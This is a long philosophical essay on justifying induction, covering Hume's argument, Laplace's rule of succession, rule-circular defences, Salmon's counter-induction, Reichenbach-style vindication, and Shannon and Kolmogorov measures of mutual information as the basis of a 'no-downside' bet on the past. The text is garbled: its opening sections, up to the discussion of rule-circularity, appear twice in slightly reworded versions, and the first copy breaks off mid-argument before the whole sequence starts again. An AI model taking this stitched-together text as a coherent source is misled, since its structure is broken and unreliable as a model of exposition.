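# Justifying induction as a bet that the past carries information about the future

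## What is the problem of induction, and why do the usual answers go in a circle?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has eaten bread all their life, for example, expects the next loaf to nourish them. Science depends on the same kind of inference. The philosopher Wesley Salmon remarks in *The Problem of Induction* that a "science" which only summarised past observations would not deserve the name. The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies such inferences.

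The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem of induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He rarely used the word "induction", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had found a special problem with it. Philosophers have since paid the problem much more attention. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction*, held that if it has no solution, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

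Some defenders of induction give up trying to show that the future will be like the past. They treat relying on the past as a bet that gains something if the past carries information about the future and loses nothing if it doesn't. This is a modest answer to Russell's worry, and it appeals largely because Hume so thoroughly ruled out more direct answers.

### Hume's argument

Hume grants that people who have found bread nourishing always do expect the next loaf to nourish them. He asks what reasoning takes them from the one thought to the other. His argument that no such reasoning exists runs roughly as follows, in a shortened form of the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

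1. The inference from past loaves to the next loaf relies on the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for the uniformity principle would have to proceed either by logic alone or from experience.
3. Logic alone can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. A change in the course of nature is conceivable and involves no contradiction, so logic cannot establish the uniformity principle.
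4. Every argument from experience to the unobserved already relies on the uniformity principle, so an argument from experience would take for granted the very thing in dispute.
5. There is therefore no argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning from past loaves to the next one.
6. If an inference needs such a chain in order to have a justification, then induction has none.

In the third step, Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. Nobody expects this, but the description makes sense. In the fourth, he considers the reply that experience has taught us the hidden powers that make bread nourishing. Experience has at most taught us what powers past loaves had, and future loaves could have the same colour and texture without those powers.

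Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to conclude that induction has no justification. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce our expectations. Hume attributes them to custom. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, the mind expects heat from the next flame. He did not recommend that anyone stop making such inferences. To the objection that his own conduct refutes his doubts, he answers that he is "quite satisfied in the point" as an agent, but as a philosopher wants to learn the foundation of the inference.

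Salmon makes a convincing case that the argument applies to elaborate scientific theories tested by their consequences, as well as to crude generalisation from instances. However elaborate a theory is, its content goes beyond the observations that support it, so we still need to justify the extra content.

A more serious complaint is that the uniformity principle is too vague to support every induction. The future resembles the past only in some respects. A person who has been under forty on every birthday so far has no reason to expect the same of the next one, and Nelson Goodman's "new riddle" of which patterns to project sharpens the difficulty. John Norton and Samir Okasha conclude that each induction relies on its own local assumption, which some further induction supports. This may well describe scientific practice better, but as an answer to Hume it replaces a circle with a regress,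 since each supporting induction needs its own assumption. Philosophers disagree about whether that is much of an improvement.

### Settling for probability

The third step rules out a logical proof that the next loaf will nourish, but not obviously a proof that it will *probably* nourish. In the decades after the *Enquiry*, Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the mathematics such a proof would need.

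Suppose an urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Before the first draw there are four possible histories of two draws: white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to the possible histories before anyone has observed anything. Laplace treated every proportion of white balls in the urn as equally likely, and this works out to a probability of 1/3 for white-white, 1/3 for black-black and 1/6 for each of the mixed histories. If the first ball is white, only white-white and white-black remain, and the probability that the second is white too is

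(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

After *n* white balls in *N* draws, Laplace's probability for white on the next draw is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89.

This result depends on the prior as well as the arithmetic. If each of the four histories instead has a probability of 1/4, the probability of a second white ball after a white first ball is 1/2. If longer histories of the same length are also equally probable, the probability that the next ball is white is still 1/2 after a hundred white balls in a row. Laplace's prior builds in a numerical version of the uniformity principle by giving more weight to histories that repeat than to histories that do not.

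Laplace defended his choice by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. Both priors satisfy it, since one gives equal probability to every proportion and the other to every history. Neither contains a contradiction, and preferring Laplace's because urns have behaved that way in the past would again be arguing from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a purely logical argument for one prior. Probability theory does make it clear that the assumption enters through the choice of prior.

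### Two kinds of circle

Justifying induction by its past success is circular, though most people would probably justify it that way. Induction has given us medicine, navigation and reliable bridges, and no rival method has a comparable record. But that record covers only past uses, and concluding from it that induction will work next time requires induction.

Several philosophers accept that there is a circle here but deny that it is harmful. They rely on a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Braithwaite (1953). An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, and everyone agrees that such an argument is worthless as support. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Max Black's defence of induction is rule-circular. It concerns the rule that if most examined As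 have been B, we may infer that the next A will probably be B. Black observes that most past uses of this rule have led from true premises to true conclusions. He then applies the rule to those past uses and infers that its next use will probably do so too. His argument is not premise-circular, because none of its premises states that the rule will keep working.

James Van Cleve (1984) and David Papineau (1992) both hold that rule-circularity is not vicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Cleve's argument starts from externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has not established. If the inductive rule is in fact reliable, a person who applies it to well-supported premises reaches a justified conclusion, even if they have not first shown that the rule is reliable. They can reach the conclusion that the rule is reliable in the same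 way.

Another defence of induction compares it with deduction. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but declines to infer *q*. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that the inference is a good one, and he still declines. Adding premises never makes him infer *q*, because he is unwilling to use the rule. If no defence of the most basic rule of logic would satisfy someone unwilling to use it, it seems unfair to demand such a defence for induction.

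Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, gives what I think most readers find the troubling reply.

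## What is the problem of induction, and why do the usual answers go in a circle?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has eaten bread all their life expects the next loaf to nourish them. Science also depends on induction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon remarks in *The Problem of Induction* that a "science" which only summarised past observations would not deserve the name. The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies such inferences.

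The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem of induction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He rarely used the word "induction", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had found a special problem with it. Philosophers have since paid the problem much more attention. Bertrand Russell held that if it has no solution, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*).

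Some philosophers have given up trying to show that the future will be like the past. They treat relying on the past as a bet in which a person gains something if the past carries information about the future and loses nothing if it doesn't. This is a modest answer to Russell's worry, and it appeals largely because Hume so thoroughly ruled out more direct ones.

### Hume's argument

Hume grants that people who have found bread nourishing always do expect the next loaf to nourish them. He asks what reasoning takes them from the one thought to the other. His argument that no such reasoning exists runs roughly as follows, in a shortened form of the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

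1. The inference from past loaves to the next loaf relies on the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for the uniformity principle would have to proceed either by logic alone or from experience.
3. Logic alone can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. A change in the course of nature is conceivable and involves no contradiction, so logic cannot establish the uniformity principle.
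4. Every argument from experience to the unobserved already relies on the uniformity principle, so an argument from experience would take for granted the very thing in dispute.
5. There is therefore no argument for the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning from past loaves to the next one.
6. If an inference needs such a chain in order to have a justification, then induction has none.

To show that a change in nature is conceivable, Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. Nobody expects this, but the description makes sense. He gives a further argument against the reply that we have learned from experience which hidden powers make bread nourishing. At most, we have learned what powers past loaves had, and those powers could change while the colour and texture of bread stayed the same.

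Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to conclude that induction has no justification. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce our expectations. Hume attributes them to custom. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, the mind expects heat from the next flame. He did not recommend that anyone stop relying on induction. He answers the objection that his own conduct refutes his doubts by saying that as an agent he is "quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wants to learn the foundation of the inference.

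Salmon argues convincingly that the argument applies not only to crude generalisation from instances but also to science, which tests elaborate theories by their consequences. However elaborate a theory is, its content goes beyond the observations that support it, so we still have to ask what justifies the extra content.

A more serious complaint is that the uniformity principle is too vague to be what every induction relies on. The future resembles the past only in some respects. Having been under forty on every birthday so far gives a person no reason to expect the same of the next one, and Nelson Goodman's "new riddle" about which patterns to project sharpens the difficulty. John Norton and Samir Okasha conclude that each induction relies on its own local assumption, which some further induction supports. This may well describe scientific practice better, but as an answer to Hume it replaces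 a circle with a regress, since each supporting induction needs its own assumption. Philosophers disagree about whether that is much of an improvement.

### Settling for probability

Hume's point about conceivability rules out a logical proof that the next loaf will nourish, but not obviously a proof that it will *probably* nourish. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the mathematics such a proof would need.

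Suppose an urn holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. There are four possible histories of two draws: white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to the possible histories before anyone has observed anything. Laplace treated every proportion of white balls in the urn as equally likely, and this works out to a probability of 1/3 for white-white, 1/3 for black-black and 1/6 for each of the mixed histories. If the first ball is white, only white-white and white-black remain, and the probability that the second is white too is

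(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Laplace's probability for white on the next draw, after *n* white balls in *N* draws, is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89.

This result depends on the prior, not on arithmetic alone. If each of the four histories has a probability of 1/4 instead, the probability of a second white ball after a white first ball is 1/2. If longer histories are also equally probable, it is still 1/2 after a hundred white balls in a row. Laplace's prior puts more weight on histories that repeat, so it builds in a numerical version of the uniformity principle.

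Laplace defended his choice by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. Both priors obey it, since Laplace's treats all proportions alike and the other treats all histories alike. Neither contains a contradiction, and preferring Laplace's because urns have behaved that way in the past would be arguing from experience again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a purely logical argument for one prior. Probability theory has, however, let them see clearly where the assumption enters.

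### Two kinds of circle

Most people would probably say they trust induction because it works. It has given us vaccines and reliable bridges, and no rival method has a comparable record. But that record covers only past uses, and we need induction to conclude from it that induction will work next time.

Several philosophers accept that there is a circle here but deny that it is harmful. They rely on a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Braithwaite (1953). A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, so it gives that conclusion no support. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion that supports the same rule. Max Black gave an example using the rule that if most examined As have been B, we may infer that the next A will probably be B. Most past uses of this rule have led from true premises to true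 conclusions, so by the rule itself the next use probably will too. No premise states that the rule will keep working. Black did not offer this as an answer to Hume, but others have used arguments of the same form to answer him.

James Van Cleve (1984) and David Papineau (1992) both hold that rule-circularity is not vicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Cleve starts from externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has not established. If the inductive rule is in fact reliable, a person who applies it to well-supported premises reaches a justified conclusion, even if they have not first shown that the rule is reliable. They can therefore use the rule to reach the justified conclusion that it is reliable.

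Other defenders compare induction with deduction. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but declines to infer *q*. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that the inference is good, but the tortoise still declines. Adding premises never helps, because he is unwilling to use the rule for drawing the conclusion from them. If even this basic rule of logic has no defence that would satisfy someone unwilling to use it, it seems unfair to demand one for induction.

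Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, answers Black with counter-induction, a rule that nobody wants to defend. It predicts the opposite of what induction predicts, so if most examined As have not been B, it predicts that the next A will be B. Suppose induction was right in eighty of a hundred yes-or-no predictions, and counter-induction was therefore right in the other twenty. The inductive reasoner argues that induction has mostly succeeded and will therefore succeed next time. The counter-inductive reasoner argues that counter-induction has mostly failed and will therefore, by the counter-inductive rule, succeed next time. Each starts from true premises and follows their own rule to a conclusion that endorses it, but they cannot both be right about the next case.

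The comparison with deduction helps less than it seemed to, because bad deductive rules can support themselves too. Salmon's example is affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring *p* from *q* and "if *p* then *q*". We can start with the premises "if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black" and "coal is black", and use the fallacy itself to conclude that affirming the consequent is valid.

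The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a way of reasoning is innocent until proven guilty, and that counter-induction has a long history of false conclusions. But that history is a reason to distrust the next counter-inductive prediction only for someone who already expects track records to continue. Van Cleve's position holds up better. An externalist can say that counter-induction is unreliable and so justifies nothing, including the conclusion that it is reliable. This is consistent, but it makes the justification of induction conditional on its reliability, and a person troubled by Hume wanted to know whether induction will be reliable from now on. Papineau concedes that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It is a consistency check for people who already reason inductively. If they had found that induction had mostly failed, they would have been in difficulty.

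The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of the same circle. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he begins by asking why anyone who has seen thousands of sunrises should believe that the future will be like the past. In a sequel, *My Kind of Reflection*, he concludes that it is acceptable to use induction to judge how likely induction is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. Salmon's counter-inductive reasoner could defend counter-induction in the same way, so this argument too can reassure only people who already trust the past.

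### From validating a rule to vindicating it

P. F. Strawson thought it was confused to demand a justification for induction. He held that calling a belief about the unobserved reasonable means that it has good inductive support, so asking whether induction itself is reasonable is like asking whether the law of the land is legal. Salmon replies with Herbert Feigl's distinction between validating a rule, which means deriving it from rules or principles one already accepts, and vindicating it, which means showing that adopting it is a good means to some end. Strawson is right that nobody can validate induction as a whole, since there is no more basic principle to derive it from, but that doesn't mean nobody can vindicate it.

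Feigl made the same distinction in ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Herbert Feigl*. One can validate a particular norm by appealing to the highest norms of a moral system, but one can only vindicate the choice to adopt the system itself.

Ordinary vindications rely on induction. Feigl (1961) points out in *On the Vindication of Induction* that a prospector who digs for gold acts sensibly only if there is some evidence of gold in the area. That evidence is inductive. A vindication of induction in general cannot use inductive evidence without becoming circular, so Feigl calls it a "limiting or degenerate case" of justification. It can still use deduction to work out how well a given method would serve a given end in each way the world might go, without claiming to know which way the world will go. Hans Reichenbach built the best-known argument of this type.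 Someone who argues this way can grant that there is no argument for the uniformity principle, and dispute only the further idea that an inference has no justification of any sort without one. But they give up the claim that the prediction is true, or even probable.

Such an argument must define exactly what counts as a method and what counts as success. A prediction method is any rule that takes the record so far and returns a prediction for the next case. "Predict whichever colour has come up more often" is one, and so is the counter-inductive rule "Predict whichever colour has come up less often." "Always predict white" also counts, although it ignores the record. Salmon deliberately includes such rules among those an inductive rule has to compete with.

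A score is a number that measures how well a prediction turned out. The simplest score gives one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one. For methods that return probabilities, a finer score is useful, such as a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.51 gets about 0.24. If it does not happen, the penalties are about 0.98 and 0.26. The simpler score would rate the two forecasters equally in both cases, so a claim that one method beats another is incomplete unless it specifies the score.

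We can compute a method's score in a particular history without a prior, but the score we should expect it to earn is an average over histories, weighted by a prior. A vindication of induction that relies on expected scores therefore depends on a disputed choice of prior, unlike one that compares methods history by history.

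## What does it mean to say that the past carries information about the future?

Anyone who defends induction as a bet has to say what the bet is on. The phrase "the past carries information about the future" has a precise meaning in information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so it applies equally to loaves, urns and coins, and it doesn't require the future to look like the past.

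### Entropy and mutual information

Information in Shannon's sense is a reduction in uncertainty, and his measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible outcomes of *X* have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy of *X* is

H(*X*) = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A toss that lands heads with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. H(0.2) is shorthand for this last figure, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

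Someone who learns the past may become less uncertain about the future. To find out by how much, take each possible past, work out the entropy of the future given that past, and average the results, weighting each past by its probability. This average is the conditional entropy, H(future | past). The mutual information between past and future is the difference that knowing the past makes:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past).

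Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, so a particular observation can still leave a person less certain than before. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives an abstract example of this, and a train service can serve as a concrete version. Suppose a train always runs unless the union has announced a strike, which happens one day in ten. On strike days, the train runs half the time. Before checking the news, a passenger gives the train a 0.95 probability of running, which is an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. News of a strike raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. On the other nine days, learning that there is no strike reduces it to zero. The average uncertainty after checking is therefore 0.1 bits, and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

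The average itself is never negative, and it is zero exactly when past and future are independent. Independence means that the probability of any past together with any future is the product of their separate probabilities. In that case, learning the past leaves every probability for the future where it was, so the two entropies are equal and their difference is zero. For the converse, we can rewrite the mutual information as the average value of

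log₂ [P(past, future) ÷ (P(past) × P(future))].

By a standard theorem, this average is zero only if the fraction equals 1 for every combination that could occur. Any dependence, however weak or unusual, therefore makes the mutual information positive. Grünwald and Vitányi also prove that processing the record cannot increase the mutual information, so averages, trends and more sophisticated statistics can at best preserve the information in the raw record.

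The bet, then, is on the redundancy assumption, the assumption that I(past; future) is greater than zero.

### Two coins

A simple example of a past that matters is the repeating coin. Its first toss is fair, and every later toss repeats the previous result with probability *r*. Heads and tails are on the same footing, so any single toss, considered alone, is as likely to land one way as the other. Someone who has seen nothing is therefore 1 bit uncertain about the next toss. If *r* is 0.8, someone who has seen the last toss is only H(0.2) = 0.722 bits uncertain, so the last toss carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the next. If *r* is 0.5, it carries none. (A coin with *r* = 0.2, which usually switches, carries as much as one with *r* = 0.8.)

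An observer can call this coin correctly four times in five, yet adjacent tosses share only 0.278 bits, because bits do not measure the proportion of correct guesses. The engineer John Kelly showed that they are nevertheless a natural unit for a gambler. The shared information also falls quickly with distance. Tosses two places apart agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and share only 0.096 bits.

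In the repeating coin, one toss affects the next, but a toss can also carry information about the next without affecting it. Suppose an ordinary coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely, as Laplace assumed with the urn. Two tosses then agree with probability 2/3, and they share 1 − H(1/3) = 0.082 bits. Neither toss influences the other, but the first is evidence about the bias, which affects how likely the second is to land heads. If we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the tosses share no information, because the first can't add to what we know about the bias.

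| Coin | Both heads | Both tails | One of each | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating, *r* = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.278 bits |
| Repeating, *r* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unknown bias, all equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.082 bits |
| Known bias of 0.7 towards heads | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0 |

### Describing the repeated part once

The word "redundancy" comes from another way of writing the same quantity:

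I(past; future) = H(past) + H(future) − H(past, future).

Entropy is also the average number of bits that the most efficient code needs to record an outcome, at least for long runs of outcomes. The formula therefore gives the number of bits saved by describing past and future together instead of separately. Two tosses of the repeating coin with *r* = 0.8 take 2 bits to describe separately and 1.722 bits together, a saving of 0.278 bits. The saving arises because whatever the two parts have in common needs describing only once. In an extreme case, a description of two copies of a novel needs only one copy of the text and an instruction to repeat it.

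The common content is a saving in the length of the description, and it need not be a passage that someone could cut out of both parts. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that the mutual information between two strings can be large even when there is very little common information of that kind.

Information theorists also use "redundancy" more broadly, for any regularity that makes a sequence compressible. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) considers a coin with a known bias of 0.7. Its record can be compressed by about 0.119 bits per toss because one side comes up more often, but its past and future share no information. A compressible past is therefore not enough to satisfy the redundancy assumption, which concerns the information the past shares with the future.

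In *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, the cognitive scientist Chris Thornton (2011) describes five white swans of various sizes, some flying and some swimming. The most efficient description he finds is a single pattern, a white swan of any size that is either flying or swimming. That pattern also covers a swan that was not among the five, a medium-sized one in flight. Thornton concludes that a system can arrive at generalisations just by describing its data efficiently, without assuming that nature is uniform. This is a plausible account of where generalisations come from, but he grants that they predict successfully only if the world *is* uniform. The account therefore leaves open Hume's question of what justifies expecting the next swan to fit the pattern.

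### Long sequences

Comparing one toss with the next can miss a pattern. Suppose two tosses are fair and independent, and a third lands heads exactly when the first two agree. Neither of the first two carries any information about the third on its own, but together they carry a full bit. Induction therefore depends on the information that the whole record carries about the whole future.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby call this predictive information in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. Crutchfield and Feldman use an older name, excess entropy, for the case where both past and future are infinite. They describe it as the cost of amnesia, since it measures how much more random the future would seem to an observer who suddenly forgot the past.

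For the repeating coin, predictive information stays at 0.278 bits however long the record grows, because only the last toss helps predict later ones. Similarly, knowing what day of the week it is gives log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits about the future sequence of days, and old calendars add nothing. For the coin of unknown bias, predictive information keeps growing, because a longer record gives a better estimate of the bias. Bialek and colleagues show that it grows roughly as ½ log₂ *N* for a process with one unknown parameter, where *N* is the number of observations, so each additional bit takes about four times as many tosses.

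Even then, most of the record is useless for prediction. A hundred tosses of the coin of unknown bias have a total entropy of about 75 bits, but only about 2.7 of those bits help predict later tosses. The rest record the order in which heads and tails fell. Bialek and colleagues prove that the useful share approaches zero as the record gets longer. So a world can satisfy the redundancy assumption even if nearly everything we observe in it has no bearing on the future.

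The results in both papers assume that the process is stationary, meaning that a given pattern has the same probability at any time. Mutual information can be defined without this assumption, but the assumption becomes important when someone tries to measure the information in a real record.

### A single history

Shannon's measure applies to a set of possible histories with probabilities attached, but the world has only one history. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov considered this a serious gap. He said the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but it is unclear how to apply it to the information in a novel.

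Kolmogorov's alternative drops the probabilities. Let K(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string *x* and stops. If *x* is the record of the past and *y* the record of the future, the algorithmic mutual information between them is

K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*, *y*),

where K(*x*, *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. Suppose *x* records a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits can print it. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, a program for both needs only a few more bits, and the two share about a million. If *y* records a million fresh tosses, the program for both is almost certainly about two million bits long, and they share next to nothing.

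Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average of this quantity over possible histories is close to Shannon's mutual information, within a margin that depends on the length of the program needed to compute the probabilities. Shannon's formula takes the probabilities as given, whereas a program has to include any it uses. As a result, two long records of tosses of a coin with bias 0.7 do share a few bits in Kolmogorov's sense, and those bits describe the bias.

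Kolmogorov's version avoids the question of where the probabilities come from, but no algorithm can compute K for every string. The value of K also depends on the programming language, up to a constant, so "greater than zero" means little unless the shared amount is large compared with that constant. This version also doesn't help anyone find out whether the redundancy assumption is true, because *y* includes the part of history that nobody has seen yet.

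### Whose probabilities?

In Shannon's version, the amount of information depends on the probabilities, so we need to know what those probabilities represent. In *On Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1945) distinguishes two concepts of probability, both of which he considered legitimate. One is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and the other is an event's long-run frequency. He regarded support as a matter of logic, though many later philosophers treat it as a reasoner's own degree of belief. Frequencies, or the chances that produce them, are facts about the world.

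If the probabilities are the reasoner's degrees of belief, the redundancy assumption is a choice of prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares the prior's role in induction to the role of non-logical axioms in a deductive theory. Both are starting assumptions that the rules of inference do not supply.

The even prior, which gives every history of draws from the urn the same probability, has no redundancy. It keeps the probability of another white ball at 1/2 even after a hundred white balls in a row. Carnap's explanation, put in terms of the urn, is that only two histories of 101 draws fit any given record of the first hundred, and these two differ only in the last draw and are equally probable. The probability would therefore still be 1/2 if fifty of the hundred balls had been white, or none. Carnap says that adopting this prior amounts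 to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". In Shannon's terms, the mutual information between past and future draws is zero, wherever one divides the sequence.

The even prior strongly favours some frequencies over others, even though it gives every sequence the same probability. Far more sequences of a hundred tosses contain about fifty heads than ninety, so the even prior gives a probability of about 96% to a total between 40 and 60. Laplace's prior gives that range about 21%. A person with the even prior is as confident as someone who knows that the coin is fair, so no run of heads changes their prediction for the next toss.

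In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby describe a similar failure to learn. If a process has infinitely many unknown parameters and nothing constrains them, predictive information falls to zero. Observers can learn only if they rule out some possibilities or at least treat them as less likely.

Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible total, then divide that probability equally among the arrangements that produce the total. For a single property this is Laplace's prior, and Carnap later made the rule one member of a family of rules. He admitted that the rule's simplicity was not a sufficient reason to adopt it and that only its consequences could justify it. He objected that the even prior contradicts the basic principle of inductive reasoning. This is true, but it doesn't give someone who questions that principle a reason to accept it.

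Consistency doesn't settle the matter either. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) argues that the problem of induction dissolves if probability extends logic to incomplete information, because we then aim to keep our beliefs coherent and don't have to prove that nature is uniform. But the even prior is as coherent as Laplace's, and someone who holds it can follow every rule of probability and still learn nothing about the future from the past.

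Treating the probabilities as the reasoner's own creates another difficulty. Someone who adopts Laplace's prior thereby makes I(past; future) positive, even in a world of pure noise. Nothing that happens could show the assumption that the past carries information about the future to be false, whereas a bet needs a fact that decides whether it wins.

Chances in the world would provide such a fact, but then Hume's argument applies to the redundancy assumption just as it does to the uniformity principle. Estimating the mutual information from a long record doesn't avoid this problem. If a coin has repeated its last result in 80% of a million tosses, the estimate will be close to 0.278 bits, but applying it to tomorrow's toss requires the process to be stationary, which is a uniformity principle in mathematical form.

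The redundancy assumption also leaves out some useful learning if it concerns only chances. Suppose a coin has a fixed 0.7 chance of landing heads. Its tosses are independent, so relative to the chances, past tosses carry no information about future ones. Yet a person who does not know the bias can learn about it from past tosses and make better predictions. One could restore the dependence by treating the bias as the result of a chance process, perhaps at the mint. But it is less clear what that would mean for the laws of nature, since nobody has reason to think that a chance process selected them. Neither interpretation is entirely satisfactory, and a defender of the bet has to keep track of which one they are using.

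### Comparison with the uniformity principle

In the *Treatise*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, Hume's principle is that nature never changes its course and that unobserved instances "must resemble" the ones we have observed. The redundancy assumption is weaker. It allows exceptions, such as the repeating coin breaking its pattern one time in five. It also comes in degrees, and a thousandth of a bit is enough to make it true.

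Most importantly, the claim that the past carries information about the future doesn't specify any respect in which the two must resemble each other, so it avoids the complaint that the uniformity principle is too vague. Suppose a person has been under forty on every birthday so far. Defenders of uniformity, unlike defenders of redundancy, have to explain why this is the wrong kind of resemblance to project. Past birthdays carry a great deal of information about the next one, and they indicate that the person will be a year older.

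The redundancy assumption is not simply a weaker form of Hume's principle, because uniformity can hold when the assumption fails. Crutchfield and Feldman point out that mutual information is also zero when either variable is already certain, because there is then no information to share. Suppose a coin has heads on both sides and the observer knows it. Every toss resembles every other, so uniformity holds, but past tosses carry no information about future ones.

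The assumption's generality also limits its use. The uniformity principle is vague, but it at least implies that we should expect more of the same. If someone accepts only that the past and future share information, then seeing a coin land heads ten times in a row gives them no reason yet to expect heads rather than tails on the next toss.

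## How does the no-downside argument run, and where does it come from?

Nobody needs to establish the redundancy assumption in order to bet on it. Someone who defends the no-downside argument works out how a person who relies on the past would do if the assumption were true, and how they would do if it were false. Each time, the comparison is with a person who ignores the past, meaning that they would predict in the same way whatever the record contained. Always calling heads is one way of doing this, and drawing lots is another. The argument has four premises:

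1. Either past and future share information or they do not.
2. If they do, relying on the past leads to better predictions than ignoring it.
3. If they do not, relying on the past leads to predictions that are no worse.
4. It is reasonable to choose an option that is better than the alternative in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none.

The conclusion is that it is reasonable to rely on the past.

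### Weak dominance

The repeating coin gives a simple case. Suppose a person knows that the coin repeats its last result with probability either 0.8 or 0.5, but has no idea which. They can call the last result each time, or always call heads.

| | Past and future share information (*r* = 0.8) | They share none (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the past (call the last result again) | Right 80% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
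| Ignore the past (always call heads) | Right 50% of the time | Right 50% of the time |

Calling the last result again weakly dominates always calling heads, because it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. If the table is right, the conclusion follows from the fourth premise, and the person doesn't have to know which column they are in.

They don't need a probability for each column either. If they do give probability *p* to the coin with *r* = 0.8, their chance of a correct call is 0.5 + 0.3*p* when they follow the last result and 0.5 when they always call heads. Following the last result is slightly better even if *p* is one in a hundred, and the two options tie only when *p* is zero.

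The argument therefore favours relying on the past only for someone who thinks the past and future might share information. Someone with the even prior, which gives every history the same probability, expects to be right half the time whatever method they use, so the table gives them no reason to look at the record. But Hume's argument can't justify their certainty that the past is uninformative. A proof of that would have to come from logic or experience, and it would fail for the same reasons as a proof that the past is informative. Hans Reichenbach argued similarly in 1936 that we would have to give up the assumption behind induction only if we knew it to be false, which we don't. Shaffer quotes the passage in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* (2019).

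The table's results look neater than they should because the rule in the first row happens to suit the coin. Each toss of a coin with *r* = 0.2 gives just as much information about the next, but anyone who always predicted a repeat of the last result would be wrong four times in five. The second premise holds only if "relying on the past" means using the information correctly.

Reasoning by dominance also requires that the choice doesn't affect which state the world is in. A student might reason that they will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in both cases they would enjoy a party more than revising. This overlooks that revising makes them more likely to pass. Whether bread nourishes presumably doesn't depend on whether anyone relies on past loaves, but a regularity in share prices can disappear once enough traders bet on it.

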